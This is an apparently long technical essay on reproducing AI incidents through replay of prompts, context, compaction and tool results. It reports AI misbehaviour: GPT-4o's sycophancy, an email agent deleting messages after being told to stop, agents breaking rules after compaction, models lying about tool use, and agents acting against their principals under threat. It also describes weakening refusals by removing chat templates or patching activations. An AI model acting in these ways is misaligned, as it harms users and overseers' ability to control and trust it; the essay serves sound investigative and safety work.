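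An outsider who tested Grok with the system prompt from xAI's public repository would presumably have missed these lines, because a code path added them by accident. The published prompt contained another suspicious sentence, and if a test with that sentence had produced offensive replies, it would have seemed to confirm that the sentence was the cause. Tests of the language model alone would also have missed the lines. xAI says that no other service based on its Grok models was affected.

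The effect of the second of the three lines also depends on the conversation. It told Grok to match the tone of the post, and xAI says this led Grok to reinforce leanings, including hate speech, that users had already expressed in the same thread. An engineer could restore all three lines but still get a harmless reply by sending one neutral post. To check its fix, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the original replies.

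xAI's account says that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk seemed to disagree on 12 July, when, as Maginative reported, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. The two claims are partly compatible. xAI's experiments are evidence that this model needed those lines to behave as it did. They are no evidence that another model would have produced the same posts from the same lines, and finding out would take a second model and the original threads. A repair to the prompt can stop the incident while a weakness in the model waits for some other instruction to bring it out.

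### A fault in the weights, softened by a prompt

OpenAI had the reverse case in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to training. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

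In this case, an engineer with the updated weights could probably have seen the fault without ChatGPT's harness, but the system prompt affected how strongly it showed. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, a step it says was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

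A user's complaint from Saturday therefore involves the new weights and the old prompt. A rerun early on Monday would probably have used the same weights with a new prompt and given a milder answer, and a rerun on Wednesday would have used the older weights. An investigator who knew about the rollback but not Sunday's prompt change would have no good explanation for Monday's result. The records therefore need to date the system prompt as well as the model snapshot.

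User memory can also affect whether an incident is reproduced. OpenAI says that in some cases memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT users as a whole, but an incident involves one user. If that user's saved notes record a grievance or a grand plan, the model may have more to agree with than it would in a new account. A team could measure average behavior well by testing a hundred new accounts and still miss why this conversation went so badly.

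OpenAI's checks before launch had missed the problem as well. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. So passing the provider's own tests is weak evidence against a customer's complaint, unless those tests cover the kind of failure the customer describes.

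### The chat template

The *chat template* uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. These markers differ between model families. A provider's chat API normally adds them automatically, but an engineer who runs an open-weight model from a script may have to add them by hand. If they are missing, the model usually still answers fluently, so the engineer may not notice the mistake.

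Omitting the chat template's markers matters because much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can depend on them. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and looked at the part of the template between the user's message and the reply. On harmful requests, many of the models' attention heads (the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones) gave less weight to the request and more to the template than they did on harmless ones.

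To find out whether the models relied on that information, Leong and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a harmful request, but replaced some of its internal values with those from a harmless request, and measured the change in its readiness to comply:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{harmful}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{harmless}})\big) - m(x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Here $m$ is a score for how ready the model is to comply, which the researchers read from its final layer, and $r$ is the set of values they overwrite. IE, the indirect effect, is large when the overwritten values strongly influence the decision. The score $m$ separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Patching a few important heads at the template's positions raised compliance sharply, while patching the same heads at the request's positions changed little.

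Leong and colleagues then kept the patch in place while the models wrote full answers to requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. The models complied about as often as they did under three specialised attacks, and sometimes more often. The Llama-3 models, which had resisted those attacks best, complied notably more often under the patch than under the attacks. In one case, Llama-3-8B answered a request for advice on bullying a child with the words "A simple math problem!" and then gave the advice. The opening presumably came from the harmless request that supplied the patch.

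This is good evidence that the decision to refuse draws on the template's positions, but Leong and colleagues changed values inside the model and left the markers in the input. They do not claim that every safety-trained model works this way. Forgetting the template is a cruder change, and its effect needs to be measured separately.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how smaller models learn from larger ones, but it also tests three small models on HarmBench requests, first with the full prompt template and then with parts of it missing. An automated judge decided whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

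| Model | Full template | Without start and end markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18 | 16.38 | 22.31 | 35.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.56 | 15.69 | 17.81 | 14.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.69 | 32.44 | 48.75 | 32.13 |

Llama complied almost three times as often when it received only the request, without the template. Gemma's rate changed little. Another run without the template in the same paper put it at 17.75 per cent, so differences of a few points should not count for much. Qwen did worst when the template lacked only the role markers, which identify the user and the assistant, so for that model a partly correct template was more misleading than none.

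Every change in the table raised the success rate, so a model rerun without its template will tend to look less safe than the deployed one. The size of the error depends on the model, and further training can change it. Budathoki and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to imitate a larger model, using examples without the template. On another set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, this copy complied 19.18 per cent of the time with the template and 40.99 per cent without it. The original Gemma complied 16.04 per cent of the time with the template and 19.92 per cent without it. A company that retrains a model therefore cannot assume that its copy will be as sensitive to a missing template as the original.

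These tests measured whether small models refuse plainly harmful requests in a single message. Nobody has shown that a missing template would change a refund decision, where the model must apply a shop's rule and has no obvious harm to refuse. Still, before rerunning an open-weight model, the engineer can easily check the template by printing the complete text that the script feeds the model, including the markers, and comparing it with what the deployed server builds from the same messages.

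## Restoring the conversation the model actually saw

An engineer can print the complete input with every marker in place and still have the wrong conversation between the markers. The *transcript*, the stored messages that customers and support staff can scroll back through, may differ from the context that the harness sent to the model. The two nearly match in a short chat but can have little in common after hours of work, and rerunning the transcript then tests a conversation that the model never had.

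### How the transcript and the context drift apart

Compaction accounts for most of the difference. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, coding harnesses usually start compaction when the context is 90 to 95 per cent full. The new context usually holds only the system prompt, a summary of the earlier conversation and an instruction to continue, though some harnesses also keep the last few turns word for word.

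Harnesses can also truncate the context by pruning old tool results. In the version that *Benchmarks* tested, the harness kept the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaced older results with a note that it had cleared them, but kept the tool's name and the search terms. If the refund agent had looked up the policy early in a long session, the transcript would include the limit it read, but the context would contain only a record of the search.

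Some systems add text that the user never wrote. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about signs of danger in a person's earlier chats. ChatGPT uses them in later chats when they bear on a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. A rerun from a new account lacks these notes and any other saved memories, and a rerun from the same account lacks the notes once they have expired. The reply might then be less careful than the original. The notes can also be wrong. In OpenAI's own evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

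### Why the full transcript can hide the failure

Suppose the engineer in the refund case now has the right weights, system prompt and template, and pastes in the entire visible conversation, including the message that set the new limit of 100 dollars. The agent searches, gets the outdated page with the 500-dollar limit, and has both figures in its context. It probably declines the refund or asks a colleague. After 20 such runs, the engineer reports that the incident does not reproduce.

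The engineer's first attempt, with one message and no limit, at least ended in a refund, as the deployed run had. The rerun with the full transcript looks much more faithful, but it is further from the deployed run on the one point that mattered, because it includes the message whose absence had let the refund through.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how losing a rule from the context affects an agent's behaviour. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule early on, did some harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the rule still in the context, none of the seven models ever broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, and the two worst models did so in 59 per cent. In a task similar to the refund case, where the agent must not buy anything above 100 dollars, violations rose by 43 percentage points after compaction.

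To separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long context, Chen wrote alternative summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, though that is short for a working agent. Chen forced the summaries to be brief, and the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent as the word limit shrank from 300 to 15, so the 30 per cent figure depends partly on that choice.

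The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule appears. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which many harnesses preserve. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came as a user's instruction and by 33 when it came in a tool result. The refund case fits this pattern fairly well. The instruction to follow the policy page was in the system prompt and survived, but the new limit came in an ordinary message and did not, so the agent followed the policy page and got the wrong number.

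In the best-known real case of this kind, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue wrote that she had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent lost the instruction and kept deleting while she told it to stop. The explanation is Yue's, but if it is right, an investigator who tried to reproduce the incident in a small test inbox would have seen the agent behave well, as it had in Yue's own test.

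Forcing compaction on a shorter conversation does not solve this. Wang and colleagues, whose inbox test was inspired by Yue's case, also varied the length of the history. In one set of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90 per cent of users' side instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as it grew towards 100,000.

### The summary as evidence

If the harness saved the summary it wrote during the incident, the engineer should use that text. A newly written summary of the same conversation may differ on the point that matters. Wang and colleagues' inbox figures show the size of the difference. Let $D$ be a session in which the summary dropped the instruction, $K$ one in which it kept it, and $F$ an unapproved deletion:

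$$P(F) = P(D)\,P(F \mid D) + P(K)\,P(F \mid K) = 0.75 \times \tfrac{28}{75} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{25} = 0.30.$$

An investigator who uses the original faulty summary, which omits the instruction, should see deletions in about 37 per cent of reruns. If the harness writes a new summary each time, the rate should fall to about 30 per cent, because a quarter of the new summaries keep the instruction. If the investigator pastes in the full transcript instead, there will perhaps be no deletions, since the agent deleted nothing before compaction. These rates measure different things. The first measures how the agent behaves once the instruction is gone, and the second also reflects how often the harness loses it.

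When the original summary is missing, the investigator has to generate new ones with the same summarising model, prompt and length limit. Chen found that the choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. With summaries from GLM-5.1, the three agents tested each broke the rule in 7 to 13 per cent of runs. GLM-5.1 broke it in 53 per cent of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek's model. There were only 15 runs for each pairing of agent and summariser, but the gap is large. Switching to a cheaper or stronger summariser may therefore change the failure rate even if the agent stays the same.

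The number of compactions also matters. ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild existing software, sets three rules against cheating. *Benchmarks* found about one of the three missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. OpenAI's GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average when the harness triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, and no more than about twice at 380,000. A rerun with a different threshold can therefore end with different rules in context, even if everything else matches.

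Summaries sometimes contain rules or approvals that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions*, had small open-weight models carry out record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks and compared their summaries with a log of the true permissions. In one case, Ben Mehta approved a rename and then withdrew his approval, but the summary still recorded him as having approved it. Working from that summary, the agent made the change in two of four reruns. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent made the change in none.

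False approvals and restrictions are rare in summaries. In new runs of the test tasks, two AI readers confirmed false approvals in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of the other's, and false restrictions in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent. The readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Across two sets of reruns, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120, but Chu decided to pool those sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. Even one confirmed case is useful to an incident investigator. If the refund agent's summary had claimed that a manager approved the 480 dollars, reading the transcript would not have revealed that claim.

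### The reasoning that Claude Code deleted

One of the three faults that Anthropic found behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code also changed the context without changing the visible conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the context on each later turn includes the reasons for past edits and tool calls. Anthropic also caches the input of recent requests, which makes the next request in a session faster and cheaper. If the session is idle long enough, the cached copy expires and the service has to process the whole history again.

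Anthropic wanted to reduce the processing needed when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear the old reasoning once, then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, every later request in that process made the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the rest. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, this counted as a new turn, and the model lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

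Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reported that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug also caused this, because each request with missing reasoning no longer matched the cached copy and the service had to process it in full. An unexplained rise in uncached input is therefore a clue that the harness has altered the history.

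Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because they were running an internal server-side experiment on message queuing that customers did not have. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. The faulty change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it released the fix on 10 April.

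Some users routinely worked in stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison had 11 idle Claude Code sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in fresh ones.

A customer who repeated the failed request in a new session would have found nothing wrong. An engineer who pasted in the saved conversation with all its reasoning would also have missed the failure, because that restores the reasoning the bug had removed. To see the failure, someone had to leave a session idle for over an hour, come back, and continue for several turns, in a build that the display change did not protect from the bug.

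Losing reasoning harms some models more than others. *Benchmarks* tested a harness that discards reasoning before it writes each summary. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such fall. These results don't rule out harm to Opus from the Claude Code bug, because the bug removed reasoning on every turn and the benchmark covered only three papers with two runs each. But an engineer who reruns an incident involving lost reasoning on a substitute model might miss the effect entirely.

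### What a long conversation does to a model

Even when the harness drops nothing, a model can behave differently late in a conversation. After cases of people using ChatGPT while in acute crisis, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

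Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026 the company reported further gains in long conversations, of 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 16 per cent for harm to others, but did not give the underlying rates. Because these are the company's own tests, they are better evidence that the models improved than of how reliable they are. The problem has also returned in a new form with agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training for this kept a model aligned for longer.

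The most detailed experiment on multi-turn failure is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing a function or solving a school maths problem, with each task given in three versions. The "full" version gave the whole instruction at once. In the "sharded" version, a simulated user revealed it piece by piece over several turns. The "concat" version listed the same pieces in one message, to check that splitting the instruction had not spoiled it. Each model ran ten times on each version of each task, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

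Every model did worse on every task in the sharded version, by 39 per cent on average. In the concat version the models kept 95.1 per cent of their full-instruction performance, so the loss came from the conversation, not the wording. The concat result is the most useful one for investigating a failure, because an engineer who gathers everything the customer asked for into one clear message has built a concat version, and a failure that depended on the turns will probably not recur.

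Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The models' good runs, those at the 90th percentile for each task, got about 16 per cent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace this to four behaviours. The models propose complete answers too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, neglect the middle turns, and write long answers that introduce more assumptions. When the simulated user restated every requirement at the end, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It had scored 90.9 when it got the same requirements in a single message, so the earlier turns still lowered its score by about 14 points.

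Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the design on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Performance still dropped in conversation, but the size of the drop varied widely by model and task. Models that did well when given the full instruction were not reliably steadier in conversation. About a third of the cases with complete scores (977 of 2,989) showed a clear loss in the sharded version.

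Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were lowering their scores. They kept the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each reply was as long as the original. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the gain in those conversations came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening them.

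This is weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens, since no reply in the experiment could exceed 1,000. In contexts that long, the amount of text may matter more. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that work with images as well as text, compared how models used past evidence before and after compaction. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B did much better after compaction than late in the long context, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse, and GPT-5 was nearly stable throughout. So compaction can fix a failure as well as cause one. If an investigator restores the full history to a model that does better after compaction, the rerun may produce a failure that the deployed system did not have.

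Scores also decline over real conversations, though the evidence about the cause is weaker. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models on threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the third, and Claude Haiku fell by 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and comparing average scores by turn cannot rule that out.

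A rerun with only the last message removes all of these mechanisms at once. The context is too short to trigger compaction, so no summary can omit the limit or include an approval that nobody gave. The model has no earlier wrong answer to build on and no old reasoning to lose, and the conversation is too short for safeguards to weaken. If the failure still occurs, none of these mechanisms was necessary for it, at least in the rerun. If it disappears, any of them could be responsible.

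### Prefix replay, step by step

Prefix replay avoids this by starting from the recorded context. Let $U_T$ be the user's last message, $H_T$ the visible transcript up to and including it, and $c_T$ the context that the harness built from that transcript. The one-message rerun estimates $P(F \mid U_T)$, the chance of failure given the message alone. Pasting in the transcript estimates $P(F \mid H_T)$, and prefix replay estimates $P(F \mid c_T)$, the chance of failure that applied in deployment.

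The investigator first chooses the turn to replay from. For the refund case, the obvious choice is the model call that produced the refund, just after the search returned the outdated page. Replaying from there tests whether the model pays when its context holds that page and no 100-dollar limit. Starting one call earlier lets the model decide again whether to search. Starting before the compaction also makes the harness write a new summary, which tests whether the limit is lost again. Luan and colleagues found that later starting points reproduce more failures, but they also hold more of the history fixed. A careful investigator will often use two starting points, one right before the harmful act and one before the earliest event that might have caused it.

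The next step is to restore the exact context at that turn, and the best source is the request the harness sent to the model. It has the summary in place of the old messages, placeholders for the pruned tool results, any inserted memories, and only the reasoning that survived. It should also have any settings that tell the server to clear something, such as the one behind the Claude Code bug, because the server applies those after the request leaves the harness. If the request no longer exists, the investigator has to run the transcript through the same version of the harness and mark the summary as a reconstruction.

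The investigator then has the model regenerate its next output several times and counts how often the failure returns. The recorded reply has to be left out of the context, or the model will continue from its own mistake. Chu's reruns are a good example to follow. Chu restored both the text and the simulated environment to the moment of compaction, ran the agent four times from there, and then did the same with only one sentence of the summary changed.

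A replay that lasts several turns needs user messages, and the recorded ones may stop making sense. For example, if the refund agent now declines, the customer's recorded reply might still thank it for the 480 dollars. Li and colleagues replayed recorded messages anyway, and state that their results don't account for what users would have done differently. When reproducing an incident, it is usually better to stop at the first reply that departs from the record and score that reply.

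Even with an exact conversation prefix, the model may not repeat its behavior. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. A footnote warns that the model might not take the same action each time, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not perfectly rebuild the environment. A replay without misbehavior could therefore mean that the model did nothing wrong that time, so the safeguard was never tested.

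### Summaries and simulated users as substitutes

Investigators who lack the context, or cannot afford to send 100,000 tokens many times, often put a summary of the conversation before the last message. The summary is a new compaction, written by an engineer who already has a theory of the incident. If the engineer thinks the lost limit was the cause, the summary will probably omit the limit and include the outdated page. A refund in that rerun shows that those facts are enough to produce one, but not that they were the facts in the deployed run. A summary also removes the model's earlier replies and reasoning, so the rerun cannot test a failure that resulted from them.

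A simulated user, a second model that plays the customer, can respond to whatever the agent says until the conversation ends. Unlike prefix replay, it is suited to measuring how often customers with this kind of request end up with a wrongful refund. It can also show how the agent gets into the state from which it fails, whereas prefix replay starts from that state. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the scoring models in fewer than 5 per cent. But they caution that the conversations are not representative of real ones, which they think would go worse. Their simulated user always supplied all the information eventually and seldom wandered off the subject.

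Simulated conversations also vary from run to run. Laban and colleagues set both the assistant and the simulated user to temperature 0 and still found a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs of the same task. In the refund case, a hundred simulated customers might produce a dozen wrongful refunds, most of them in conversations where the harness never lost the message about the new limit. That would be useful to know, and the shop might have to fix it, but it would not explain why this customer got 480 dollars.

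## Restoring tool results and the outside environment

Prefix replay gives the model everything it had read up to a chosen point, but the run usually continues from there, and the replay must return a result for each new tool call. In the refund case, the model searches for the shop's policy page, and the result largely determines whether the customer gets 480 dollars.

### When the tool result is the cause

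An agent can rarely check what its tools return. The refund agent read a 500-dollar limit on an outdated page, and after compaction nothing in its context contradicted that figure. If the shop has since deleted that page, an engineer who replays the conversation with a working search tool will see the agent find the 100-dollar limit and decline the refund.

A tool result can contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or document and that an agent may obey when it reads the text. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) includes six small example incidents, and in one of them an injection replaces the account that an agent is about to pay. A rerun with harmless text in place of the injection would presumably pay the right account.

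Error messages and refused permissions also change what an agent does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) remark in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. Reruns tend to miss these failures because engineers usually have wider access than the agent had and test when the services are working. For example, if the policy database had refused the refund agent's request and the agent had used a cached page instead, an engineer rerunning the task as an administrator would not see the agent fall back on the cached page.

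An agent's environment can give it a motive to misbehave. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios where an agent might act against the people it works for. Misbehaviour rose with the threat the agent faced and its opportunity to act, and was near zero when both were absent. If a rerun left out the message that carried the threat, the agent would probably behave well.

It helps to write down what a rerun estimates. Let $c$ be the context when the model calls the tool, $o$ a possible result, and $P_E(o)$ the chance that the environment $E$ returns it. The chance of failure is then

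$$P(F) = \sum_o P_E(o)\,P(F \mid c, o).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's search returned the outdated page one time in ten, and that the agent pays out in 90 per cent of runs after reading it and in 5 per cent after reading the current page. The failure rate in deployment would then be 13.5 per cent. An engineer who replays the recorded page every time will measure 90 per cent, and one who searches the corrected site will measure 5 per cent. Both measurements are correct, but the way the engineer supplies the tool result determines which failure rate is measured.

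### Four ways to answer a tool call

The simplest way to restore tool results is to give the model the ones it got the first time. Because these never change, any variation between reruns comes from the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment based on the same idea, with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Replaying recorded results is also safe because no tool runs.

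Recorded tool results stop working when the model does something new. If the log holds one search for "refund limit" and the agent searches twice in the rerun, or searches for "exceptions to the refund limit", the log has no result for the new call. Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's software, gives the third call to a tool the third recorded result for that tool, and stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than before. This catches the extra search but, as Chawla and Koul acknowledge, misses calls made in a different order. Because it matches calls by tool and position, it would presumably return the old page for the reworded search. Even an identical call can get a misleading result if the tool depends on something outside its recorded input, such as the time of day or the contents of a database.

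Investigators need a rule for deciding whether a replay shows the same behaviour as the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) sets out five levels for comparing them: the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the calls, the arguments passed, and the results returned. Changing an account number in a request usually affects what a tool does, but reordering the fields may not.

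When a tool call has no match, the investigator can end the run there if the harmful act was the next step. If the act came later, the run has to continue. Returning an error would add a tool failure that the deployed run never had, so it is usually better to get the missing answer in one of the other ways.

A live call goes to the real service, which can answer anything the model asks but has changed since the incident. The shop may have corrected its page, and the customer's order may now appear as refunded, which gives the agent a new reason to decline. A live rerun can also repeat the harm by sending a second 480-dollar refund. Williams and colleagues describe the same problem for unreleased models, which could leak data or damage systems during a test meant to predict such harm. Read-only access prevents most of this, but a read-only payment service cannot accept a refund, so the agent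 would get an error at the step under investigation.

A restored snapshot is a copy of the files, databases and software as they were at the time of the incident. It can answer new tool calls if the answer is in the copy, so the refund agent could reword its search or run it twice and still get what the shop's database held that day. But the cause of the incident may lie outside the copy. If the outdated page came from a search provider's cache, a snapshot of the shop's own database contains only the correct page, and the rerun ends in a refusal. Other people's actions and expired logins are also hard to restore.

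The fourth source is another language model, which reads the tool call and writes a plausible result. It can answer any call without touching a real system, but plausible results leave out the oddities that cause incidents. If the call fetches a refund policy, the model will write a sensible page with one consistent limit, because nothing in the request would lead it to produce an outdated copy with the wrong number.

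One rerun can combine all four. In the refund case, the engineer could return the recorded page for the recorded search, use a snapshot of the policy database for new searches, and replace the payment service with a dummy that reports success without sending money. The engineer should log which source supplied each result, because a failure that appears only after a simulated result is weaker evidence.

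Mixing recorded and live steps also suits testing a repaired tool. Chawla and Koul keep the model's recorded request, such as a call to sell 1,000 shares, and run the new version of the tool on it. They made 192 slightly broken variants of the repaired tools in their six incidents, and the tests caught every variant that let the recorded unsafe action through. A baseline that replayed every recorded result caught none, because the tool's code never ran. All six agents used simulated models, so the experiment provides evidence about testing tools but doesn't show how a real model would respond when a repaired tool refuses its request.

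### OpenAI's forecasts of its own deployments

Williams and colleagues have the best measurements of how closely reruns can match real use. Their method, *deployment simulation*, uses prefix replay on a very large scale to predict, before a model's release, how it will behave in use. They sample conversations from the previous model's deployment, remove identifying information, cut each one after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about what a tool returned. After the release, the same graders score real traffic from the new model, so the predicted rates can be compared with the observed ones.

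Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve models. They left out business customers, traffic through the API and the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. They regenerated only one reply per conversation.

They publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

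The main comparison is with "challenging prompts", OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that have provoked misbehaviour in the past. For categories whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). These cases are pooled over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were a registered forecast, and there deployment simulation was right in all four cases and challenging prompts in two. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were for extremist content, where they had produced no violations from any model and so could not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

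The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Deployment simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories than the simplest baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. But deployment simulation's average score was no better, so the main registered hypothesis failed. It did better than challenging prompts for 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution against treating that result as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected two errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes.

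The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

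To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the conversations both matched deployment, any remaining gap had to come from the rerun's environment. The largest errors did come from there, and the researchers estimate that with a perfect environment the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the production version and which they have since changed.

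An incident investigator likewise has the right model and the right conversation, but a slightly different environment from the original. At the real rate of calculator hacking, 10,000 reruns would have a 97 per cent chance of showing it at least once, compared with 16 per cent at the simulated rate.

### Simulated tools for a coding agent

ChatGPT conversations contain far fewer tool calls than the work of a coding agent, which can make hundreds in one session. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested a tool simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. The simulator is a language model, GPT-5.4, that writes the result of each call. They gave it four kinds of help:

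- the original session, so that a repeated call gets the recorded answer, including any error, and a similar call gets something close to it
- the code as it stood at the time, including files the user had not yet committed, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands and return their real output
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

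The list amounts to the mixture of sources described above, with the language model filling the gaps. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. Recorded results have the same limit.

To test realism, a judge also based on GPT-5.4 read the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order. It then had to pick the real one. The simulated continuation fooled it 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four kinds, about what guessing would give.

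That result is impressive, but the researchers tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might spot flaws that this one overlooks. A continuation can also look real even though its tool results are false. For reproducing an incident, the better evidence is that GPT-5.4, rerun in the simulated environment, misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. But those rates are averages over many sessions, and a simulator could match them without reproducing the stale page that led to a particular refund.

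### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Few investigators outside a company have its logs, let alone its employees' code. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a substitute. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

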